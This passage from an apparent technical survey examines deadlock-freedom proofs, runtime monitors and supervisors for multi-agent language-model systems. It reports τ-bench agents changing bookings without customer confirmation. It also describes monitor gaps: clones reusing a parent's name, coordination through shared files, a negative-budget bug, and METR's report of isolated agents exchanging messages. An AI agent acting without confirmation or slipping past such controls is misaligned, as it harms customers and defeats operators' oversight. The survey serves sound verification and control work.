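In one of these tasks, the failed protocol had the same fault as the workers who took the merge lock and the test server in opposite orders. A developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the agent that ran the tests could hold the server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this deadlock, but nine runs with the protocol recorded no deadlock or livelock. The agents did meet fewer goals in those runs when faults occurred.

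### Why agents with a checked protocol still get stuck

The monitor checks whether a worker is permitted to take each step, but not the order of the steps. Suppose the verified protocol requires every worker to take the merge lock before the test server. If the language model takes the server first, the monitor allows it, and the circular wait becomes possible again. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks in the monitored runs to such departures from the protocol. They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its program.

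A second gap is that some repairs simplified how agents retry in the formal protocol so that TLC could finish a search that was taking too long, while the agents in the simulation kept the original retries. The model then no longer over-approximates the real agents, so its proof doesn't carry over to them. In the comparison of failed and passed protocols, the benefit was less consistent for these tasks.

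TLC also limits each channel to three waiting messages by default, and it reports a longer queue as a violation instead of skipping the runs that produce one. If a protocol passes, no queue in the model ever exceeds three messages, so a higher limit cannot reveal a new fault. Four of five tasks with many channels passed again at limits of five and seven. The fifth did not finish within 300 seconds even at three, so its pass in the main test presumably relied on a lower limit or simpler retries. The running agents have no such limit, because the monitor lets them send any number of permitted messages.

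For systems that create agents, the most important restriction is that the protocol names every agent. TLC's result for seven agents covers only those seven. Extending it to eight would require a cutoff or another general argument, which the search doesn't provide. The monitor wouldn't fill this gap. It would reject every request from a clone with a new name, because the clone would have no permitted channels or locks. A full copy that used its parent's name would pass the monitor, but TLC didn't check cases where two agents act under one name.

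### Protocols that exclude deadlock by construction

A designer can avoid searching for deadlocks by using a language in which every valid protocol is deadlock-free. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) take this approach in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. In their language, a program called a workflow describes a set of these charts. Their tool ZipperGen runs these workflows.

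In one example, a planner agent writes a plan and decides whether a person should review it. If so, the reviewer sends comments to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator.

*Projection* derives each agent's own program from the workflow. The message from the planner to the executor becomes a "send" in the planner's program and a "receive" in the executor's, and it is left out of the other agents' programs. Every receive therefore has a matching send, whereas a designer who wrote the four programs separately could easily leave a receive unmatched.

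Each decision is made by one agent, here the planner, and projection makes that agent send the outcome to every other agent involved in either branch. Without this message, the orchestrator couldn't determine whether to expect comments. It might accept the executor's result first and then be unable to complete the workflow correctly. In a loop, the deciding agent sends a message before each repetition and another at the end.

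Bollig and colleagues prove that every partial run of the projected programs can continue to a complete run. Their proof builds up from single messages to sequences, decisions and loops. Sequences are the hard case, because a fast agent may start the second part while others are still on the first. The proof shows that the slow agents can always complete the first part in a way that fits what the fast ones have already done. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every inference, has confirmed the result.

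This theorem is about projection itself, so it applies to every correctly typed workflow, with any number of agents. Changing the workflow doesn't require repeating a search. But each workflow names its agents in advance, and no others can join while it runs.

The language also requires agents to receive messages in the order that the workflow specifies. Suppose a coordinator lets worker 1 merge, waits for it to finish and then lets worker 2 merge. The two workers never merge at the same time, but worker 2 must wait even if it is ready an hour before worker 1. Bollig and colleagues leave more flexible orders to future work.

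The theorem covers workflows that nobody has seen in advance. In ZipperGen, a language model can write a new workflow during a run, using worker agents whose names the developer has declared. ZipperGen rejects the workflow if it fails the checks on syntax, types and data. Otherwise, ZipperGen projects the workflow, creates the workers and runs them with their own channels. The new workers cannot use the channels or variables of the workflow that started them, and only return a result to it.

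In a small test, six older language models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. Each model had ten cases, with up to eight attempts per case. Three models never produced an acceptable workflow.

| Model | Cases accepted within eight attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer. The whole expression was supposed to count as zero if it contained a division by zero, but the faulty workflows set only the division to zero and returned −10. A proof that messages cannot deadlock does not rule out errors of this kind.

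The theorem assumes that every loop ends and treats each language-model call, tool call or human decision as a single action that returns. If a call never returns, the agents that need its result wait forever. Treating each call as a single action also leaves out any locks taken inside tools. If two agents call tools that take the merge lock and the test server in opposite orders, the agents can deadlock, but the workflow still passes every check because it contains only two independent actions.

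### A protocol for each agent's session

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies a protocol to a single agent's session. A Python class serves as the agent template and defines in which situations each tool is available and which situation follows. A refund agent, for example, must verify the customer's identity, then propose an amount, then ask a person for approval. Before each turn, Concordat offers the language model only the tools available at that point, and it rejects a call to any other tool before the tool runs. The model therefore cannot skip the identity check. TraceFix's monitor does not enforce the order of steps in this way.

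When a developer defines a class, Concordat checks that every state in its protocol is reachable and can lead to a final state. It also compares a new template with the one it extends. If someone adds an "instant refund" tool that skips the identity check, Concordat rejects the new template and reports the path the tool would have opened. This comparison is useful for systems whose templates change over time because it prevents a derived template from bypassing the original protocol.

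Sikaroudi tested the approach on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent. The airline's rules require a clear "yes" before any change to a booking. The customers had instructions to push back the first time the agent asked, for instance by telling it to stop asking and just do it. The standard agent changed bookings without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. With Concordat, the agent never changed a booking without a "yes". Success rates did not differ significantly.

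Concordat's result of zero violations partly follows from the set-up, because the same keyword test decided both when Concordat offered the tools and what counted as a violation. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation. Still, the standard agent's violations show that a rule in a prompt doesn't always prevent unconfirmed changes. In the first set of Haiku runs, τ-bench gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the bookings ended up as expected.

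A rule about a single session doesn't depend on how many other sessions there are. For example, if the Concordat library works as intended, none of 1,000 refund agents can skip its identity check. Concordat has 59 unit tests but no formal proof that its code is correct.

Concordat's checks can miss deadlock between agents. The worker that takes the merge lock first and the newcomer that takes the test server first would both pass, because each protocol on its own can always reach its final state. The checks show that a protocol has a next step, but not that the tool call for that step will return. As future work, Sikaroudi proposes deriving each agent's protocol from a common one.

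Concordat also divides budgets for tokens and tool calls when one agent hands work to another. It subtracts what the new agent receives from its creator's budget, much as a parent splits its risk budget among its children. The design was sound, but an early version of the code left out the requirement that amounts not be negative, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount.

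### Can newly created agents form a waiting cycle?

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, describes agents that no protocol can list beforehand. The language model's output is a program, written in a language called SPELL, that determines what the model reads next and whether to start other agents. An agent can send another a question and sleep until the other replies, so a circle of agents could form in which each sleeps while waiting for the next. O'Connor argues that SPELL's rules for sleeping and waking prevent this.

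The argument uses a graph with an arrow from agent *a* to agent *b* whenever *a* is asleep and waiting for a response from *b*. Three kinds of step can change the graph:

- A new agent appears, awake or asleep, with no arrows.
- An awake agent asks one or more others and falls asleep. This adds an arrow to each of them and wakes any that are asleep. An agent that wakes up loses its outgoing arrows, so it is no longer waiting for anyone.
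- An awake agent falls asleep without asking anyone, for instance because it has finished. All arrows to it disappear, and any agent that was waiting only for it wakes up.

O'Connor defines deadlock as a state in which every agent is asleep and at least one is waiting for another. His claim that no step leads from a non-deadlocked state to a deadlocked one is false if taken literally. If agents 1 and 2 are waiting for each other while agent 3 is awake, the state isn't a deadlock by his definition, but it becomes one as soon as agent 3 finishes.

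A stronger invariant shows that a run never reaches such a state. The run starts with one awake agent and no arrows. Awake agents never have outgoing arrows, and every new arrow points to an agent that is awake after the step. A cycle through the new arrow would need an outgoing arrow from that agent, so no cycle ever forms.

Following the arrows from any waiting agent therefore leads to an agent that is waiting for nobody. That agent is awake, because the third kind of step removes all arrows to an agent that falls asleep without asking. So every waiting agent depends, directly or through others, on one that is awake, which rules out both a global deadlock and a waiting cycle among only some of the agents. The argument holds for any number of agents, including those created during the run, and the agents do not have to be interchangeable.

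However, an agent can wake up without an answer. If agent 1 asks agent 2 a question, and agent 2 replies with its own question and waits, agent 1 wakes up. It may then ask again, and the two can repeat this forever in a livelock, like the delegation loop that Allegrini and colleagues describe. SPELL's instructions to language models also include a warning that an agent waiting for a newly created one may wake to an empty message, because the new agent finished its first turn without replying.

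The rules have no step for an agent that disappears. If agent 2 crashes while agent 1 is waiting for it, the arrow remains and agent 1 never wakes. The rules could treat a crash like falling asleep, removing all arrows to the lost agent and waking any agents that were waiting only for it. The invariant would still hold, but the software would have to detect the crash. An agent whose language-model call never returns causes the same problem, because it still counts as awake.

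The graph also leaves out other kinds of waiting. Suppose agent 1 takes the merge lock, asks agent 2 a question and sleeps until it gets an answer. Before answering, agent 2 runs a shell command that waits for the lock. Each agent is now waiting for the other, but the graph shows no deadlock because it records agent 2 as awake. O'Connor makes a similar exception for background computations, which can wait for one another forever.

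The argument doesn't establish whether the software follows the three rules. Two agents may act at nearly the same moment, and the code must prevent their actions from mixing in ways the graph doesn't allow. O'Connor writes only that version 0.1.0 appears to do this, and he later replaced the communication protocol in version 0.4.0, so the argument may not apply to current versions.

SPELL's multi-agent features have had little practical testing. On ordinary benchmark tasks, SPELL agents tried to delegate work to other agents only twice, and both attempts failed. In three games designed to require several agents, concurrently running agents communicated validly in 9 of 24 trials with GPT-5.4 and in 22 of 24 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

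### Agents that act on outdated information

Agents can also interfere with each other without getting stuck. A worker may read a file and spend several minutes writing a change while another worker merges a new version of that file. The merge lock still ensures that only one worker merges at a time, but the first worker's change is based on old code.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies failures of this kind. In Khan's model, a finite set of agents shares a memory and a list of tools. Each operation reads some values, generates a response and then writes its results. The model has no step that creates an agent. It defines four anomalies:

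- *Stale generation*: an agent writes a result based on a value that has changed since it read it. For example, it books a flight for 14 June after the user has moved the trip to 21 June.
- *Phantom tool*: the available tools change between an agent's choice of a tool and its use.
- *Causal cascade*: an agent's work depends on an earlier result that another agent has withdrawn.
- *Tool-effect reordering*: effects outside the system, such as payments, happen in a different order from the operations that caused them.

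TLC found an example of each anomaly with two agents and at most four operations. These examples show that the anomalies can occur, but such a small check can't show that a defence works in larger systems. For the defences, Khan used Verus, which checks proofs about Rust programs. Verus confirmed 274 statements, including that the detector reports an anomaly exactly when the recorded operations contain one.

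The proofs cover less of the running software than this number suggests. Khan built three complete systems for running agents and verified each only against stale generation. One locks the data while an agent works. Another, which uses serializable snapshot isolation, checks whether the data have changed before writing. The guarantee for the third holds only if every operation writes something, and in one test the system missed 3% of cases. Separate programs handle the other three anomalies. The one for causal cascades also ran with real language models and prevented the anomaly in all 120 sessions in which an agent withdrew a plan.

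Prevention adds overhead. Locking increased costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with gpt-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while serializable snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8% in one workload. Locking also makes agents wait for each other. The proofs don't cover progress or threads that crash while holding a lock, so a system could pass all 274 checks and still partially deadlock when a worker crashes.

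The detector's exactness also depends on the language model always giving the same output for the same input. Software that records and replays a run can meet this assumption, but a language model's answers usually vary. The record of a single run is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent that read an outdated value would have written the same result after reading the new one. Without this assumption, Khan claims only that the detector's reports are correct, not that it finds every anomaly.

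### What each tool leaves open

None of these tools proves that any number of agents can share locks without deadlock. The waiting-graph argument allows new agents to appear during a run, but it applies to replies, not locks. The type system of Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova also covers any number of created agents, but it only restricts what they may do and doesn't limit how long they may wait.

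| Tool | What it models | What it proves or enforces | Is the set of agents fixed? | What stays unchecked in the running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceFix | messages, locks and counters in one protocol | TLC finds no deadlock, shared lock, leftover lock or unread message; a monitor blocks undeclared operations | yes, three to seven agents in the tests | order of steps, livelock, retries left out of the model |
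| ZipperGen | messages, decisions and loops in a workflow | every partial run can be completed, for every valid workflow | yes within a workflow, but a running system can generate new workflows | calls that never return, locks inside tools, correctness of answers |
| Concordat | the order of tool calls in one agent's session | every protocol state can reach an end; the model gets only the tools allowed at that point | one agent per protocol, any number of separate sessions | waiting between agents, whether tool calls return |
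| SPELL | which agents are waiting for replies | no waiting cycle, by an argument on paper | no, agents can appear during a run | crashes, livelock, locks, whether the code follows the rules |
| Khan's detector and prevention systems | reads, writes and tool use on shared data | exact detection of four anomalies; the three complete systems prevent stale generation, one of them conditionally | the model has a finite set and no creation step | progress, crashes during locking, anomalies missed when outputs vary |

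## What can checks during operation add?

A *runtime monitor* watches a running system and reports or blocks steps that break a rule. It checks the agents that actually exist, so it can catch some faults that a proof misses because the formal model differs from the running system.

### What a finite run can show

A monitor observes only the finite run so far. It can report a violation of a safety property, but it can't confirm that the property holds, because the next step may violate it.

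Checks during operation usually can't tell from the run so far whether a progress property holds, such as every worker eventually getting the merge lock. A worker that has waited three hours might still get the lock, and even if every worker so far has got it, a later one might wait forever.

A designer can set a deadline instead. "Every waiting worker merges within an hour" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation once a worker has waited an hour. But the report doesn't show whether the worker is stuck or the system is only slow. A monitor with access to the agents' rules can sometimes distinguish the two. If agent 1 can act only after agent 2 replies, and agent 2 only after agent 1 replies, neither will ever proceed, so the monitor can report a deadlock immediately.

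*Detecting* a failure means reporting it after it happens, *blocking* means refusing the step that would cause it, and *recovering* means changing the system afterwards, for example by taking a lock away from a stuck worker. Two simultaneous merges may already have damaged the code by the time a monitor reports them, so enforcing the rule against them requires blocking. A deadlock often causes only delay, so detection and recovery may be enough.

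### Searching a graph of waiting agents

O'Connor's argument about SPELL used a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. A monitor can build such a graph during a run. If each agent waits for at most one other, the monitor can follow the arrows from any waiting agent until it reaches either an agent that isn't waiting or one it has already visited. In the second case, there is a deadlock.

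An agent may also wait for several others. A cycle still means deadlock if the agent needs all their replies, but it may be harmless if one reply is enough. Suppose agent 1 waits for agent 2 or agent 3, agent 2 waits for agent 1, and agent 3 is working. Agents 1 and 2 form a cycle, but a reply from agent 3 frees them both.

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a waiting graph to coordinate agents in two video games. A language model writes a list of actions for each agent in a single call. An agent's list can include waiting until another agent reaches a milestone or until something in the game meets a condition, such as an enemy becoming visible. A program carries out the lists and searches the waiting graph for cycles in every frame. If it finds one, the language model writes a new plan.

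The graph contains only the first kind of waiting. Suppose one cook is waiting for the soup to be ready, and a second cook, who still has to add the last onion, is waiting for the first cook. Neither can proceed, but the graph has only one arrow, so it has no cycle. SyncPlan also has a small neural network that estimates whether the plan still fits the state of the game. The network might trigger a new plan in this case, but this isn't guaranteed.

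SyncPlan completed 93.0% of tasks in one kitchen layout with scripted disturbances, such as dropped items, while the best competing method based on language models completed 71.5%. These results don't show how much the deadlock check contributed, because the main ablation tests switched off the neural network but not the check.

In those tests, the success rate fell from 94.1% to 23.5% when the language model replanned at fixed intervals instead of when needed. You and colleagues attribute the drop to new plans disrupting half-finished ones. A new plan may also contain another cycle, so replanning after each deadlock doesn't guarantee progress.

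### Passing probes between agents

A central waiting graph requires one program to track every wait. If the agents run on many machines, their reports arrive at different times, and the graph may show a cycle that never existed. Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983) proposed algorithms that send messages called *probes* along the waits instead. If a probe returns to where it started, there may be a cycle.

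*Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas, 2025) adapts this idea to *black-box* monitors, which observe an agent's messages but not its internal workings. The agents in the paper are ordinary programs that answer requests. Each agent has its own monitor, which keeps a list of the agents waiting for that agent's reply. Whenever the agent sends a request, its monitor creates a probe with a unique identifier. Probes travel from an agent to those waiting for it.

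In the example below, three agents ask each other for help in a circle.

| Event | What the monitors do |
|---|---|
| agent 1 asks agent 2 | monitor 1 creates probe *p*; monitor 2 lists agent 1 as waiting |
| agent 2 asks agent 3 | monitor 2 creates its own probe; monitor 3 lists agent 2 |
| agent 3 asks agent 1 | monitor 3 creates its own probe; monitor 1 lists agent 3 and, because agent 1 is itself waiting, sends *p* to monitor 3 |
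| *p* reaches monitor 3 | agent 3 is waiting too, so monitor 3 forwards *p* to monitor 2 |
| *p* reaches monitor 2 | agent 2 is waiting too, so monitor 2 forwards *p* to monitor 1 |
| *p* reaches monitor 1 | monitor 1 recognises its own probe and reports a deadlock |

If agent 3 had not been waiting, monitor 3 would have discarded the probe. If agent 1 had received its reply in the meantime, monitor 1 would have cancelled *p* and ignored its return.

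Rowicki and colleagues first tried forward-moving probes, as in the 1983 algorithms, and found a false alarm. Suppose agent 1 waits for agent 2, and agent 2 waits for agent 3. Monitor 2 sends a probe to agent 3, which meanwhile replies to agent 2 and then sends a request to agent 1. Agent 3 is now waiting for agent 1, and agent 1 is still waiting for agent 2, so the probe returns to monitor 2. If agent 3's reply is still on its way, monitor 2 reports a deadlock although agent 2 is about to continue. Backward probes avoid this false alarm because monitor 3 removes agent 2 from its list when it sends the reply, and so no longer forwards probes to agent 2.

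### When agents join or leave during detection

The formal model has a fixed set of agents that never stop running. The results should still hold for fresh clones, because an agent that has just joined and hasn't exchanged any messages is in the same position as one that existed from the start but hasn't done anything yet. However, the new agent's monitor must be running before the agent exchanges its first message. If an agent in a cycle has no monitor, probes stop there and the deadlock goes unreported.

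Suppose a fresh clone, agent 4, asks agent 1 for help after the cycle has formed. Agent 4 is stuck too, but because no agent is waiting for it, its own probe never travels anywhere and its monitor never raises an alarm. Monitor 1 or another monitor in the cycle has to notify it of the deadlock.

A full copy causes a different problem. If agent 1 copies itself while waiting for agent 2, the copy also waits for a reply. Agent 2 has only one request to answer and replies to agent 1, so the copy waits forever, even though it isn't part of any cycle of waiting agents.

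Departures need special handling as well. If agent 2 leaves while *p* is on its way, the cycle is gone, but agent 1 is still waiting for an agent that no longer exists. Three things must happen:

- Agent 2's monitor, or a program that outlives it, sends an error message to every agent waiting for agent 2. Monitor 1 treats this as a reply and cancels *p*.
- Monitor 3 removes agent 2 from its list.
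- No later agent receives agent 2's name, since it might otherwise receive messages meant for agent 2.

If agent 2 held a lock when it left, the program that manages the lock must also release it, as after a revocation. An alarm raised just before agent 2 left may be out of date by the time somebody reads it, so a recovery program should check that the agents are still waiting before stopping any.

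### What the black-box monitors guarantee

Rowicki and colleagues prove two main results for their fixed set of agents. First, the monitors are transparent, meaning that the system can still reach every state it could reach without them, and they add no new behaviour except delays in passing on messages. Second, the monitors report a deadlock only if there is one, and after any deadlock an alarm remains possible. If every component keeps getting a turn, the alarm eventually comes. The proof assistant Coq has checked these proofs, except for the last step in proving that the alarm eventually comes.

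The results apply only when each agent handles one request at a time. While working on a request, an agent may ask one other agent for help, but must wait for the reply before doing anything else. A creator that starts one agent and waits for its result fits this pattern, but one that starts four and waits for all of them doesn't. Rowicki and colleagues have preliminary results for waiting on all of several replies. Waiting for any one of several replies is an open problem, as are requests with a time limit.

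The restriction also excludes a common kind of lock manager, which delays its reply to a worker until the requested lock is free. To free the lock, the manager has to accept a release message from another worker, but the model doesn't allow it to handle a second request before answering the first. If the manager instead replied "busy" and workers kept asking, they might never get the lock. This would be a livelock, which the monitors don't detect.

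Rowicki and colleagues measured the overhead of their tool, DDMon, on randomly generated systems with 16 to 11,000 services. Every message passes through the monitors of both its sender and its receiver, which triples the number of messages, although messages between a service and its monitor usually stay within one machine's memory. To send fewer probes, a monitor can wait before sending one and cancel it if a reply arrives. With a long enough delay, the probes added almost no traffic between services, but detection took longer. In one run with a five-second delay, a deadlock occurred after about three seconds and the alarm came at eight. The proofs cover only monitors that send probes immediately.

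### Refusing steps before they happen

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) places a program between a language model and its tools. The program keeps a Petri net whose tokens represent, for example, approvals and remaining budget. It carries out a tool call only if the call matches a transition in the net, the arguments pass a separate check, the required tokens are present and a *supervisor* permits the transition.

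The supervisor can refuse whatever the agent tries to do through the program, including tool calls, messages and changes to memory. It can't refuse tool results, human decisions, incoming messages or outside incidents. It must therefore also refuse any step after which one of these could lead to a forbidden state. Before the run, a program calculates which states are acceptable:

1. Start with all reachable states that are not forbidden.
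2. Remove every state from which a step that the supervisor can't refuse leads to a state outside the set.
3. Remove every state from which the run can no longer finish without leaving the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

During the run, the supervisor permits a step only if it leads to a state in this set. If the initial state is in the set, the system never reaches a forbidden state and can always finish. No other supervisor that gives both guarantees permits more. However, the language model may not take the steps that finish the task.

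The safety guarantee carries over from the net to the running system under four assumptions:

- The net's initial state matches the real one.
- Each real step changes the net in the corresponding way. For example, the program must not record the deletion of the production database as the deletion of a test database.
- The forbidden states cover every situation that is actually unsafe.
- No action or outside event bypasses the program.

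The calculation also requires a finite number of reachable states, so it can't cover a coordinator that may start any number of workers. Individual counting rules work for any number of agents. If every deployment uses up one approval token, deployments can never exceed approvals. The *free* token in the merge lock similarly ensures that acquisitions never exceed releases by more than one. But these rules don't guarantee that a run can finish.

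### When a refusal causes the deadlock

The newcomer described earlier takes the test server before the merge lock, while ordinary workers take them in the opposite order. If it has the server and the lock is free, then without a monitor it could take the lock, merge and return both. But if a monitor refuses its request for the lock because the order is wrong, the newcomer keeps the server, and the next ordinary worker takes the lock and waits for the server forever. The monitor causes this deadlock by refusing the lock instead of stopping the newcomer earlier, before it takes the server.

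Gu and Zhu give a similar example with an agent that releases software. Once the agent starts a release, the supervisor can't stop the software from going live. An incident may freeze all releases in the meantime, and publishing during a freeze is forbidden. A safe supervisor must therefore prevent every release from starting, but then an agent that has received approval can never finish. If a person gives the approval, so that the supervisor can't refuse that either, no supervisor can keep the system both safe and able to finish. Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor can refuse until the freeze ends. The supervisor then has to exclude only the two forbidden states out of 32.

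Refusals can also waste time without causing a deadlock, since a language model may respond by trying again. In another of Gu and Zhu's examples, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a harmless intermediate state. In that state, it proposes a forbidden step with probability *b*, so the supervisor has to refuse *b* / (1 − *b*) proposals on average before the agent chooses another step, or 99 if *b* = 0.99. A stricter supervisor that refuses entry to the intermediate state can interfere less, making one refusal on average if the agent proposes entering half the time. The calculation assumes that refusals don't change the probabilities. An agent that repeats the same refused call forever is in a livelock, although the system remains safe.

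Gu and Zhu tested the program with a script in place of a language model. Without the program, about 15% of runs deployed software without approval even when there was no attack, because the script sometimes acted too early. With the program, no run deployed without approval, and all runs finished. The token rule prevents unauthorised deployments, but the test doesn't show whether a real language model would recover from refusals as well as the script did.

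### A monitor for every agent

When the number of agents is unknown, the system can create a monitor along with each agent. DDMon does this by replacing the library function that starts a service. The new function also starts a monitor and gives other services the monitor's address instead of the service's. Only clones started through this function get a monitor automatically.

A monitor that watches one agent can check rules such as "a worker that takes the lock releases it within an hour", but it can't check that two workers never merge at once, because each monitor might observe only that its own worker acquired the lock normally. For that rule, the monitors must share information, or the program that manages the lock must enforce it. When an agent leaves, its monitor can stop only after the agent's locks are free and the agents waiting for it have received an answer.

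Monitoring and model checking can support each other. A proof can show that the steps in a model are safe for every number of agents, and monitors can check that the running agents take only those steps. TraceFix does this for a fixed group of agents, except that its monitor doesn't check the order of steps. Gu and Zhu's program also watches for outside events that its net doesn't allow when they occur. If it detects one, it stops approving actions and alerts a person, because the net may no longer match reality.

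A model checker can also run during operation, starting from the current state. It then needs to check only what can still happen to the agents present and any that may join. But the agents keep acting while it searches, so the result is useful only if the search covers those actions too.

### Checking newcomers before they start

The program that starts agents can keep a proof valid by admitting a newcomer only if its tools, permissions and starting state match a template that the proof covers:

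1. Compare the newcomer's definition file, settings and tool versions with those used in the proof. A cryptographic hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever a file changes, makes this quick.
2. Check that the proof allows its starting state. If it covers only idle newcomers, the program must reject a full copy of a merging worker or treat it as idle.
3. Start the newcomer's monitor, then start the newcomer from exactly the files that were checked.

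The third step matters because somebody could edit the file between the check and the start. Gu and Zhu use a similar safeguard for software releases. Each approval token contains the hash of the approved version and can't be used for any other.

If the proof concerns only safety, the program can also admit a newcomer that lacks some of the template's actions. For deadlock-freedom, the newcomer must have every action the proof relies on. An attenuation check isn't enough, because it would admit a worker that can take the merge lock but not release it.

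The program should not reject a newcomer for having a different language model or task message if the difference doesn't change the available steps. If it does reject a newcomer, it must notify the creator, which might otherwise wait forever for the newcomer's result.

### What monitors cannot observe

Monitors observe only the channels they are attached to. Suppose agent 1 asks agent 2 a question through a monitored channel, but agent 2 won't reply until agent 1 writes something in a shared file. Neither can proceed, but the monitors record only agent 1's wait. If the agents also pass instructions through that file, message monitors can't block those instructions.

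METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Designers therefore can't assume that agents use only the intended channels. Gu and Zhu recommend running agents in a sandbox and giving tool credentials only to a trusted program, so that agents can't act through other routes.

These measures don't ensure that the monitor receives information about outside events. If an incident freezes all releases but nobody notifies Gu and Zhu's program, it may still permit a release. It also can't stop and alert a person, because it never detects the event that should trigger the alert. Gu and Zhu suggest that the program check the current status with the source of the freeze before permitting each release.

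Reading copies of messages is also less reliable than having all messages pass through the monitor. Copies can arrive late, so a monitor may list an agent as waiting after the agent has received its reply. Rowicki and colleagues found that their own algorithm can give wrong results when it works from copies. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a deadlock detector that reads agents' logs.
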